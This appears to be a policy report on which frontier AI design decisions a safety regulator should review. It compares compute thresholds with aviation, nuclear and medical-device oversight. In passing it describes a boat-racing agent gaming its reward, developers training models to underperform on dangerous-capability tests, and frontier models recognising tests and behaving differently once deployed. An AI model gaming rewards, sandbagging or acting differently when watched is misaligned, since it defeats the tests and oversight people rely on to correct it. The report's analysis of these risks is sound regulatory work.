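# Which AI design decisions should a safety regulator review?

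## Why a regulator has to choose, and what makes a design decision worth reviewing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They write software, answer questions in chemistry and biology, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, and a model may also behave in ways its developer never intended. Governments that want to reduce these risks have to decide what their officials should examine. They could examine design decisions, which are the developer's choices about how to build or train a system, such as its architecture, its reward or the size of its training run. Developers make thousands of these decisions for a single model. Most have no traceable effect on safety, but a few may matter a great deal, and experts do not fully agree on which ones.

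### How developers build a frontier model

A developer first chooses the architecture, which is the structure of the neural network, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and how many adjustable numbers (parameters) it contains. Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, a network that relates each piece of a text to the other pieces around it. The developer still has to choose between a dense model, which uses all its parameters at every step, and a sparse one, which uses a small subset. Other decisions are whether the model will handle only text or also images and sound, and whether its intermediate reasoning will appear as text people can read. The developer also sets the hyperparameters, which control the learning process (for instance, how large a correction to make after each error).

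The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, split into words or fragments of words called tokens, and has it predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answers slightly more likely. The developer decides what data to collect, what to filter out, in what proportions to mix it, and how long to train. Together with the size of the network, these decisions determine the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for dense models is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This total doesn't depend on how fast the chips run, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale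 and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken it to the distance a car has travelled.

A pre-trained network continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or finish tasks. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have to choose the tasks, what earns reward, and whether human raters, another model or an automatic check does the scoring. These choices can go badly wrong. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, describes how OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They rewarded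 it for points, assuming that it would collect them by finishing the race. Instead, the agent drove in tight circles, repeatedly picking up the same bonuses while crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

The last set of decisions concerns deployment, and these can change how dangerous a system is without changing the model's parameters. The developer writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, decides which actions need a person's approval, and adds filters and monitoring. It also decides who gets access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in September 2024, describes a range from EleutherAI's fully open Pythia to Gopher, which Google kept entirely closed. Meta's Llama 3.3, whose parameters anyone can download, falls in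 between.

The stages are less separate than this description suggests. Developers go back and retrain models, they use one model's output to train the next, and other people modify open models after release. So there may be no single moment when the design is complete and ready for inspection.

### Why nobody can review all of it

The most obvious obstacle to reviewing every design decision is that there are so many, and the problem is worse because they interact. A reward scheme that is harmless in a model that only answers questions might do serious harm in a model with access to a company's servers. An official who reviewed each decision separately would miss this, but there are too many combinations to review them all. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions allow 2²⁰ combinations, slightly over a million, and developers face far more than twenty decisions.

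Hiring better engineers would only partly make up for a regulator's lack of expertise, because some of what the regulator doesn't know, nobody knows. An engineer can calculate from a bridge's drawings what load it will bear, but no comparable calculation shows from a neural network's design what the trained model will be able to do. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that these systems puzzle their own creators as well as legislators, because their capabilities emerge from the interaction of the architecture with a vast body of data.

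Secrecy is another problem. Bommasani and colleagues find systemic opacity in key areas of the industry, and note that outsiders may be unable to observe even the size of a training dataset. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that only a few self-interested private actors know about the risks, and that legislators depend on them for expertise.

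Official procedure is also slow. A United States agency that wants to change a rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments, publish the final version, and then wait 30 days before it takes effect. Agencies can hurry, but a new rule can still take a year. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall within the limits and sold the results as the A800 and H800. The department announced a new rule in October 2023 and waived the usual wait, so the rule took effect in under a week.

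It might seem that a regulator could escape the problem by making developers do the work: require them to disclose everything, say, or to obtain a licence. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examine four such proposals and find technical and institutional limits in each:

- Disclosure may require information that nobody can collect, and an agency needs expertise to work out which information is relevant and whether it is true.
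- Registration depends on criteria that may not track risk. The agency also has to cope with the volume of entries, with evasion, and with other agencies that have a claim on the same systems.
- Licensing needs standards that hold across every application of a general-purpose model, which are hard to write, and it may protect incumbents from competition.
- Auditing can be effective, but it is expensive. It needs uniform criteria and auditors who are independent of the firms they examine.

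Whichever of the four an agency uses, it still has to decide which facts developers must disclose, which models they must register, what a licence applicant must show or what an auditor should examine. Guha and colleagues also describe two ways a proposal can go wrong even when it is feasible. In a regulatory mismatch, the measure does not address the harm that prompted it. In a value conflict, it serves one goal at the expense of another, as when greater privacy reduces accuracy. The Stanford HAI brief concludes that governments should first improve their own understanding of the risks. It favours adverse event reports and third-party audits under government oversight, because officials can learn from these without drastically expanding their staff.

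### What it costs to pick the wrong thing

Regulators can rarely measure danger itself, so they write rules about a proxy, something easier to measure. The standard example is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule might exist to protect pedestrians, to keep the air clean, to keep the park quiet, or for some mixture of these, with vehicles as the proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses this example to explain what it calls governance misspecification, when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

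A rule can ban too much or too little for its purpose. If the only purpose was to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because it also bans bicycles and electric cars, which emit none. If the purpose was to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because someone can carry a speaker in on foot. Time adds to the problem, since electric wheelchairs and drones may appear long after the rule is written. Proxies can still be worth using. A limit of 55 miles per hour is a crude proxy for "drive safely", but drivers and police can both apply it, and they could hardly apply "drive safely" directly.

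Two American statutes illustrate these errors. In 2011 Nevada passed the country's first law on driverless cars, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without active human intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this definition was too broad because it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow, and it was obsolete in less than six years. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a household appliance and wrote detailed rules for them, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the music industry sued the maker of an early mp3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the device.

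The resource an AI regulator is most likely to waste is attention. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a huge one confined to a laboratory. It adds that scrutiny of large training runs may push firms towards more efficient but less transparent models, or towards countries with laxer rules. Guha and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons. They find that what ChatGPT offered someone trying to start a pandemic was substantially similar to what Wikipedia offers, and warn that rules aimed at language models could leave laboratories and suppliers of raw materials without oversight. Their comparison used an older model, so it doesn't establish how much help a current one gives, but the concern about regulating the wrong thing still applies.

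Some critics doubt that regulators should look at designs at all. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules prioritize uses and impacts over technical specifications, and that lawmakers use technical proxies sparingly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports criticism that rules about models are infeasible, do little to prevent harm and stifle useful applications. It finds many of these criticisms compelling but doesn't take a side, and it says the field lacks a framework for comparing the places where a regulator could intervene, such as data, models and applications.

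The criticism is persuasive for harms that are specific to one use. If a hiring tool discriminates, it is natural to regulate hiring. The criticism is less persuasive when the hazard is present in every use of the model, as with the ability to find flaws in other people's software, or when the damage could occur before anyone has settled on a use. The case for reviewing design decisions rests on these hazards, and a regulator needs a way to tell which decisions are worth reviewing.

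### Six tests for a candidate

A design decision, or a measurable fact about one, is a good object of review to the extent that it passes six tests:

1. It tracks the harm. Systems that differ on it also differ in how dangerous they are.
2. An official can check it before training, or at least early.
3. An outsider can observe it without relying on the developer's word.
4. It is costly to disguise. A developer cannot hide it or design around it without giving up something valuable.
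5. It catches few harmless systems.
6. It stays valid as methods change.

This report's list combines two published ones. Pistillo and colleagues claim six properties for training compute: it correlates with capability and so with risk; training requires it, which makes a threshold hard to circumvent; it is objective and quantifiable; developers can estimate it before training; outsiders can verify it afterwards; and it is so expensive that a threshold spares small organisations. Bommasani and colleagues, writing about thresholds in general, argue that a useful one is a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. They raise three practical considerations: when a quantity first becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

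The test about harm draws on both the claim that compute correlates with risk and the Californian advice that a threshold should start from the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, regulators should sort models by their results on tests of that ability. If it is to watch for large-scale disruption, they should count users. Even advocates of using compute concede that it tracks harm loosely, since some specialised biological design tools need little compute and may still be dangerous.

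A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before starting it, because it has to budget for the run. It learns how the model performs on tests only after building it, and how the model affects the public only after release. A duty to handle training data in a certain way is useless if the developer finds out only after the model is on sale that the duty applied.

The test about outsiders merges four items, the two on measurement and the two on outside verification, because an outsider cannot verify a quantity that nobody can measure consistently. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that left each regulated organisation to decide whether the rules covered it, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Compute does fairly well on this test because cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, but the industry has no standard method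 for measuring and reporting total compute.

Disguise deserves its own test because developers respond to whatever the regulator measures. A company that cuts its training compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model, which discourages evasion. Known benchmarks are easier to game. Pistillo and colleagues observe that a developer could train a model to reach a particular score without changing its underlying abilities, or have it underperform on tests of dangerous ones. Gasser et al. (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, see this as a general tendency. They argue that whole development pipelines now revolve around public tests, that measures degrade under that pressure, and that the usual remedy of building a better benchmark treats each failure as a local defect. They want oversight bodies to watch for signs that their own measures are failing. A firm could also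 evade a compute threshold by training several models that each fall below it and combining their outputs.

The test about harmless systems departs furthest from its source. Pistillo and colleagues see the expense of compute as an advantage because it keeps small companies, academics and hobbyists out of scope. But a small organisation can still build a harmful system. The California report warns against thresholds based on headcount for this reason. Such a threshold could exclude a small developer like DeepSeek while including large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

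The final test, about lasting validity, comes from history and from the drawbacks that both papers acknowledge, not from the six properties claimed for compute. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original. By the late 1990s buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no figure would have worked, yet controls based on the same measure remained in force until 2006. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want legislators to provide for replacing the measure as well as updating the number.

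Half of the raw material for these tests comes from a paper that argues for compute thresholds, and a list of the merits of compute is biased towards compute. The tests about harm and lasting validity partly correct for this, because even advocates of compute thresholds say that compute does worst on them.

The tests also conflict. The facts most closely related to harm, such as demonstrated abilities or actual effects on the public, tend to become known late, while those officials can learn early are usually less closely related to it. There may be no candidate that passes all six tests. Which failures a regulator can accept depends on how it plans to use the information.

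### Triggers, design rules and outcome tests

A review trigger is a measurable fact that decides which systems a regulator looks at, without settling whether they are safe. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts by default as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A design rule permits or forbids a way of building a system. One example would be a law requiring language models to reason in readable text. An outcome test requires the finished system to pass a test, however it was built. American law regulates lead in children's products this way. A laboratory measures the total lead in any part a child can reach, and the limit is 100 parts per million.

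People who argue about AI regulation often confuse triggers for review with design rules. "Compute does not measure danger" is a serious objection to a law that bans every model above a certain size, but a much weaker one to a law that only sends such models for a closer look. Pistillo and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues would use compute thresholds only for the second purpose. The test about harmless systems matters far more for design rules, because a false alarm from a design rule can make the developer lose the product, whereas one from a trigger only leads to an inspection.

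Misses are the greater worry with a trigger, because no one examines a system that falls below the line. A second route into review can soften this. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate models that fall short of the threshold, and a scientific panel can alert it to them. Outcome tests have their own difficulty. They come late, and although an evaluation can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, proving that it lacks one is far harder. (A developer may instead submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.)

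Another problem with design rules is the attitude of the people who have to obey them. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, separates the technical challenge of developing safe designs from the social challenge of getting developers to use them, and focuses on the social one. Baum divides outside measures into constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, and incentives, which encourage or discourage them. Both generally rest on the assumption that developers would otherwise choose differently, so both need a way to check compliance and punish breaches.

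How much enforcement a constraint needs depends on the reaction it provokes. Baum notes that people mostly obey the law requiring owners to clean up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce it. At the other extreme, he cites the belief that a constitutional ban on flag burning would lead to more flag burning, because it would become a form of protest. If he is right, a ban on a design that most AI researchers already distrust might need little policing, but a ban they regard as foolish could fail even if it passed all six tests. Either kind of constraint also presupposes that somebody can identify the dangerous designs.

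## How aviation, nuclear and medical regulators choose what to inspect

Aviation and nuclear regulators, like the agencies that approve medicines and medical devices, have had to decide which parts of a design their own staff should review. They do not check every calculation behind a new airliner or watch every weld in a new reactor. Their procedures are public, and some are decades old. These procedures show how a regulator can identify the important decisions, and how much that depends on knowledge that nobody yet has about AI.

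### Level of involvement in European aviation

A company that wants approval in the European Union for a new type of aircraft, or for a major change to an existing one, applies to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company has to show that the design meets a long list of technical requirements, and EASA decides how much of the evidence to check itself. EASA calls this its "level of involvement". The governing rule, point 21.B.100 of the regulations known as Part 21, appears with detailed guidance in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*.

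The applicant first divides its evidence into items, which are groups of tests, analyses and documents that EASA can consider in isolation. For each item, the applicant proposes how much EASA should check, and EASA accepts or changes the proposal. The decision depends on how likely the item is to contain an undetected breach of the requirements, and on how much harm that breach could do.

EASA estimates the likelihood from novelty, complexity and the applicant's record. An item is novel if the technology, the requirement or the method of proving compliance is new to the industry, the applicant or EASA's own experts. A technology that competitors have flown for years is still novel for a company that has never used it. Replacing a physical test with a simulation can also make an item novel, as can a break in the transfer of know-how between teams. An item is complex if, for example, the evidence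 rests on qualitative judgement, test results need a lot of interpretation, or a small change in the assumptions could remove most of the safety margin. EASA rates the applicant's record as high, medium, low or unknown, based on its audits of the company and how earlier projects went.

EASA rates harm as either critical or non-critical. An item is critical if its failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition for the aircraft, if the item appreciably affects the cockpit's displays, controls or alerts, or if it involves a problem already known from aircraft in service. EASA uses one table to convert novelty, complexity and record into a likelihood, and another to convert likelihood and criticality into a risk class from 1 to 4. The combined results are below, with the class for a non-critical item before the slash and the class for a critical item after it.

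| Applicant's record | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Medium | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Low or unknown | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

In class 1, EASA leaves the checking to the applicant. In class 2, it typically reviews a small portion of the data and may attend a few tests. In class 3, it reviews a large amount and attends some tests, and in class 4 it also interprets the results in detail and attends many tests. Under an EASA memorandum (2024), the agency's own crew flies a small agreed number of the flight-test points in class 2 and a large number in class 4.

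An invented example shows how this works. A company wants to replace the backup battery in a regional aircraft with a lithium battery, which it has never installed before. EASA rates its record as medium for electrical systems and high for everything else. Three of the items in its application are these:

- A bracket will hold the battery in place. It is made from a familiar alloy, and the company will analyse it as it has analysed dozens of others. The item is neither novel nor complex, so it falls in class 1 and EASA doesn't check it.
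- A new battery alert will appear on the existing cockpit display, and the company will test how pilots respond to it in simulated emergencies. Nothing about it is novel, but EASA's memorandum treats scenario-based tests of this kind as complex, and anything that affects cockpit alerts is critical. With a high record, this is class 2.
- A casing is supposed to contain a battery fire. The item is novel for this company. It is also complex, because the fire tests need careful interpretation, and critical, because an uncontained fire could destroy the aircraft. With a medium record, this is class 4.

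If a company with no record applied with the same designs, the alert would move from class 2 to class 4. The bracket would move to class 2, or to class 3 if its failure could endanger the aircraft. EASA would then examine all three.

The table lets EASA leave even a critical item entirely to a company whose record is rated high, provided the item is neither novel nor complex. Several other provisions limit the danger. When the facts are uncertain early in a project, staff assume an item is complex or critical until they learn otherwise. The applicant must report difficulties that might change the classification. EASA also samples the company's project files separately and may review any compliance data, whatever the risk class.

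Some companies wanted a more refined procedure. In its response to comments on *Proposed CM-21.A/21.B-001 Issue 01*, EASA said it had left out weighting factors for novelty and complexity to keep the process as simple as possible. A slightly unusual fastener and an entirely new kind of wing therefore both count as "novel", although staff may raise or lower a risk class if they record their reasons.

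A good record is also worth money to the applicant. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019), design companies that have performed well on similar projects may certify some major changes themselves, provided the changes are of limited novelty. This gives companies a reason to be careful and candid, but it also means that the authority does the least checking on the companies it trusts most. That can go wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator, which also delegates much of its work to manufacturers, left much of the assessment of a new flight-control function to Boeing, and Boeing made the function considerably more powerful during development. The function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators usually rely on the applicant's description of a design to classify it, so the classification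 can be wrong if that description is out of date.

### Certified reactor designs in the United States

EASA decides what to examine separately for each project. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes more of these decisions in advance, when it certifies a standard reactor design that several power companies may later build. Certification is slow. Westinghouse applied for certification of its AP1000 reactor in March 2002, and the NRC (2006) announced the certification rule in January 2006.

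The certified design becomes part of federal regulations. The AP1000 rule, reproduced on FindLaw, incorporates a design control document with two tiers of information. Tier 1 contains the principal descriptions of the plant and the checks that the finished plant must pass. A company needs an exemption to depart from it. Tier 2 contains the far more detailed description that supports Tier 1. The company must follow that too, but it may change a Tier 2 detail without asking first if its own evaluation finds that the change doesn't alter Tier 1 and causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Some Tier 2 details are designated Tier 2*, and the company can't change those without the NRC's approval. The NRC took this structure from its earlier rule for the AP600, a smaller Westinghouse reactor.

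The tiers set out in advance which design decisions a regulator needs to hear about again. They work badly if too much goes into Tier 1. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to redefine all three categories, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes. The agency had found that some applicants put more in Tier 1 than necessary, so later changes with "minimal safety significance" needed its approval. It cited the two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, where it now thinks some of the Tier 1 changes the builders requested may not have mattered to safety. The proposal would allow certain departures from Tier 1 descriptions without an exemption.

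Standardisation had been one reason for fixing so much of a design. If every plant follows the same design, the NRC can settle a safety issue once, and what operators learn at one plant applies to the others. The proposal would keep that aim, but "increased standardization" would no longer be a ground for changing a certified design, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC took comments until the end of August and hopes to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so the current tiers still apply.

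The plant that a company builds may differ from the certified design, so Tier 1 includes inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each entry lists a commitment about the design, the work that will check it, and the result that counts as success. Suppose the commitment is that an emergency tank can cool the reactor without pumps. The check might be to open the valves in the finished plant and measure the flow, and the acceptance criterion would be a minimum flow rate. The company carries out the work, and NRC inspectors examine a sample of it. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets all the acceptance criteria. Unit 3 at Vogtle was the first to complete the process, in August 2022.

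ITAAC are useful because the two sides agree on the pass mark before construction, when neither knows the result. An inspector then only has to judge whether the measured flow is high enough, without reopening the argument about how much flow is safe.

The technology in some parts of a reactor, such as digital control systems, changes so quickly that a vendor may not want to settle the details years before construction. The NRC has sometimes certified a design without those details and accepted "design acceptance criteria" instead, which are limits and procedures that the final design must satisfy. The NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* later replaced these criteria with specific design information for the AP1000 reactor. A regulator can therefore begin with a rule about how a developer will make a decision, then ask for the decision itself once the developer has made it.

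Some claims about AI systems would fit the ITAAC format. A developer might commit that its model cannot send anything over the internet without a person's approval, and an inspector could test this by trying several thousand times to make the model send something unapproved. An acceptance criterion for the claim that a model has no harmful aims is much harder to write, because there is no agreed way to measure that, and a procedure for checking results doesn't provide one.

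### Drug factories and medical software

A drug factory has many more settings than its regulator could monitor. For an ordinary tablet, the manufacturer decides how long to mix the powder, how much water to add, how hot to dry the mixture and how hard to press it. Under international definitions that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted, a setting is a critical process parameter if variation in it affects a critical quality attribute. A critical quality attribute is a physical, chemical, biological or microbiological property that must stay within limits for the medicine to have the intended quality. The force of the tablet press is a typical candidate for a critical process parameter, because a tablet pressed too hard may dissolve too slowly to release the proper dose.

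Manufacturers identify these parameters from existing knowledge of the process and from experiments. In the experiments, they vary several settings together, because two changes that are harmless separately may spoil the product in combination, and measure the effect on the quality attributes. A manufacturer can then propose a "design space", the range of combinations for which it has shown that the product remains acceptable. If the regulator approves the design space, the manufacturer may change settings freely within it but normally needs new approval to go outside it.

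An AI regulator needs a very similar procedure to find out which decisions on a long list matter. Someone would first have to name a property, such as a tendency to evade monitoring, because a decision can be called critical only in relation to a property it affects. Developers would then train many models that differed in a few decisions and measure the property in each. They can do this with small models, but they can't repeat a frontier training run dozens of times, and a decision that makes no difference in a small model may still matter in a large one.

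A manufacturer may want to retrain medical software after approval, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time, as long as it follows the plan.

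For example, the plan for a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. The manufacturer could release the new version under the plan only if it missed no more cases than the old one on test images that the developers had never seen. A version for children would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

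*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) provides the case for borrowing this mechanism. The paper compares six governance arrangements: American sentencing algorithms, the FDA's regulation of AI devices, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. Rost rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements from political theory. One is corrigibility, which here means that outsiders have the power to correct or stop the system. The FDA's arrangement does best, with only one rating below adequate, while the voluntary commitments have none above strained.

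Rost calls the FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the most transferable innovation in the sample. Rost suggests that a frontier developer could specify in advance its capability thresholds, its evaluation methods and the conditions that call for outside review, and that any change beyond those limits would involve the regulator. Frontier companies' own safety policies already do some of this, but the companies enforce those policies themselves and can rewrite them, whereas a manufacturer can't change its PCCP on its own.

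The evidence for that ranking is thin. Rost assigned all the ratings alone and invites other analysts to repeat the work. Six cases can suggest a pattern but can't show its cause. The arrangements for the most capable systems are also among the youngest and weakest institutions, so the sample can't separate the difficulty of governing a capable system from the effects of a poorly designed institution. The ratings assess the institutions' design, not their performance, and none of the six requirements measures how easily a mechanism would transfer to another field. The claim about the PCCP is therefore a reasoned judgement, and the paper has no data on whether devices with such plans have turned out safer.

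Another reason for caution is that most of the AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess. About three-quarters of the more than 1,250 devices are in radiology, and Rost reports that none uses generative AI. A lung-scan program can't recognise that it is being tested, but Rost cites evidence that frontier models often can and that they then behave differently. Such a model might stay within the agreed limits during testing and exceed them in use, and Rost accepts that the PCCP would then stop working. The plan also relies on someone noticing when a device misbehaves after release, and Rost finds the FDA weaker at monitoring devices on the market than at reviewing them beforehand.

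### Whether the comparison with AI holds

All these procedures depend on knowledge accumulated over decades. EASA can treat a part as critical because similar parts have already caused trouble in service. The NRC chooses a set of accidents that a plant must withstand and uses it to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment. Its July proposal would let operators of existing plants use calculated figures, such as the frequency of reactor core damage, to justify making changes without its approval. Engineers can calculate that frequency because they have models of how pumps and valves fail and records of how often they do. Drug companies can usually measure the properties that make a tablet acceptable. For frontier AI, the record of failures is short, much of it concerns models that developers have since replaced, and no accepted model predicts the probability of an accident from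 a training decision.

Aviation's procedure also depends on having detailed requirements. EASA estimates the likelihood that a design breaks one of its requirements without anyone noticing, and warns against confusing this with the likelihood of an unsafe condition. This approach makes sense when the requirements are detailed and meeting them normally keeps an aircraft safe, but less so where few requirements exist. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed standards for robots, vehicles, medical equipment and other machines that may act without supervision, and found that most barely addressed autonomy or uncertainty, if at all. Standards bodies have done more work since then, but AI still has no counterpart to the airworthiness code, with a test for each requirement.

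Regulators can judge novelty and criticality without data on past failures. An official can establish that a training method is new to a developer without knowing how often the method fails, and can see without accident statistics that a fault matters more when a model has more access. EASA also has to deal with designs that have no history. When an aircraft has novel features that existing requirements don't adequately cover, the agency writes "special conditions", extra requirements meant to give an equivalent level of safety. It can do the same when it identifies a new hazard and there isn't yet enough in-service experience with it.

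This reply is correct but incomplete, because the table may not help a regulator choose what to inspect at frontier AI developers. These developers use new methods in almost every model, and nearly all their evidence would count as complex by EASA's standards because it needs so much interpretation. A new agency would also have to rate every developer's record as unknown. Anything novel or complex from a developer with an unknown record goes into class 3 or class 4, depending only on whether it is critical. If a general-purpose model is critical as a whole, almost everything about it falls into class 4.

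EASA's approach to modified aircraft offers a partial solution. When a company modifies an existing aircraft, the agency considers the complexity of the change, not of the whole aircraft. An AI regulator could likewise examine one model from each developer thoroughly, then concentrate on what the developer changed in the next. A new source of reward in reinforcement learning or a new way of giving the model access to tools would then stand out, while a routine refresh of the training data might not.

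EASA works with items that its experts can consider in isolation, but the parts of an AI system are harder to separate. A filter, a tool connection or a rule about human approval is fairly distinct and could be a separate item. Training decisions all act on the same parameters, so a small change to the data may alter how the model responds to a reward that the developer left unchanged. The regulator could reduce this risk by repeating its main behavioural tests on every new model, even when the declared changes look minor. Those tests would act as a check on the regulator's choice of what to review, much as EASA's sampling of project files does.

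Assessing novelty and criticality also requires judgement from people who know what is normal. In its guidance, EASA tells its staff to apply "sound engineering judgement" as well as the tables. Even long-established agencies struggle to keep staff with that judgement. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that an NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff. An AI regulator would have to recruit most of its experts from the companies whose designs they would then examine.

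## Training compute as the trigger for review

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to identify the AI models that deserve a regulator's attention. Regulators need some way to find these models because developers in Europe and the United States can train them without applying for approval. Aviation and nuclear regulators rarely have to search for designs to review, because a company must apply to them before it can sell an airliner or run a reactor.

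### Estimating the number

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it. The first method uses the rule of thumb for dense language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

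Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same network on 30 trillion tokens would double the total to 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Reaching 10²⁶, the figure in the American state laws, would take about 240 trillion tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of suitable text is around 300 trillion tokens. A developer that wanted to use that much compute would therefore build a larger network or do far more reinforcement learning.

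The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would finish training the 70-billion-parameter model in about 15 days. An official who knows the number of chips and the dates can use this method to check a developer's figure, but would have to confirm those facts separately.

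In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that accept either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider the exact method unimportant because the largest training runs grow about fourfold each year. At that rate, 30% is a little over two months' growth. The error matters more when a developer plans a run to finish just under the threshold.

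Deciding which operations to count is harder than the arithmetic. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training because, at the time, fine-tuning usually needed about 1% as much compute, companies other than the original developer often did it, and the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses a wider definition that also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of separate models that score answers or of any "parent" model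 that the new model learns from.

### What each law attaches to the number

| Law | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Notify the government, report on security, share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
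| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each model, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar to New York, with an annual audit for large developers | In force from January 2027 |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept its argument. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

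When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the line, the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024) tells it to consider these criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
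- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes is high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex assigns no weights to these criteria and sets a minimum only for the number of business users. Designation therefore depends on the Commission's judgement, whereas the compute threshold applies automatically.

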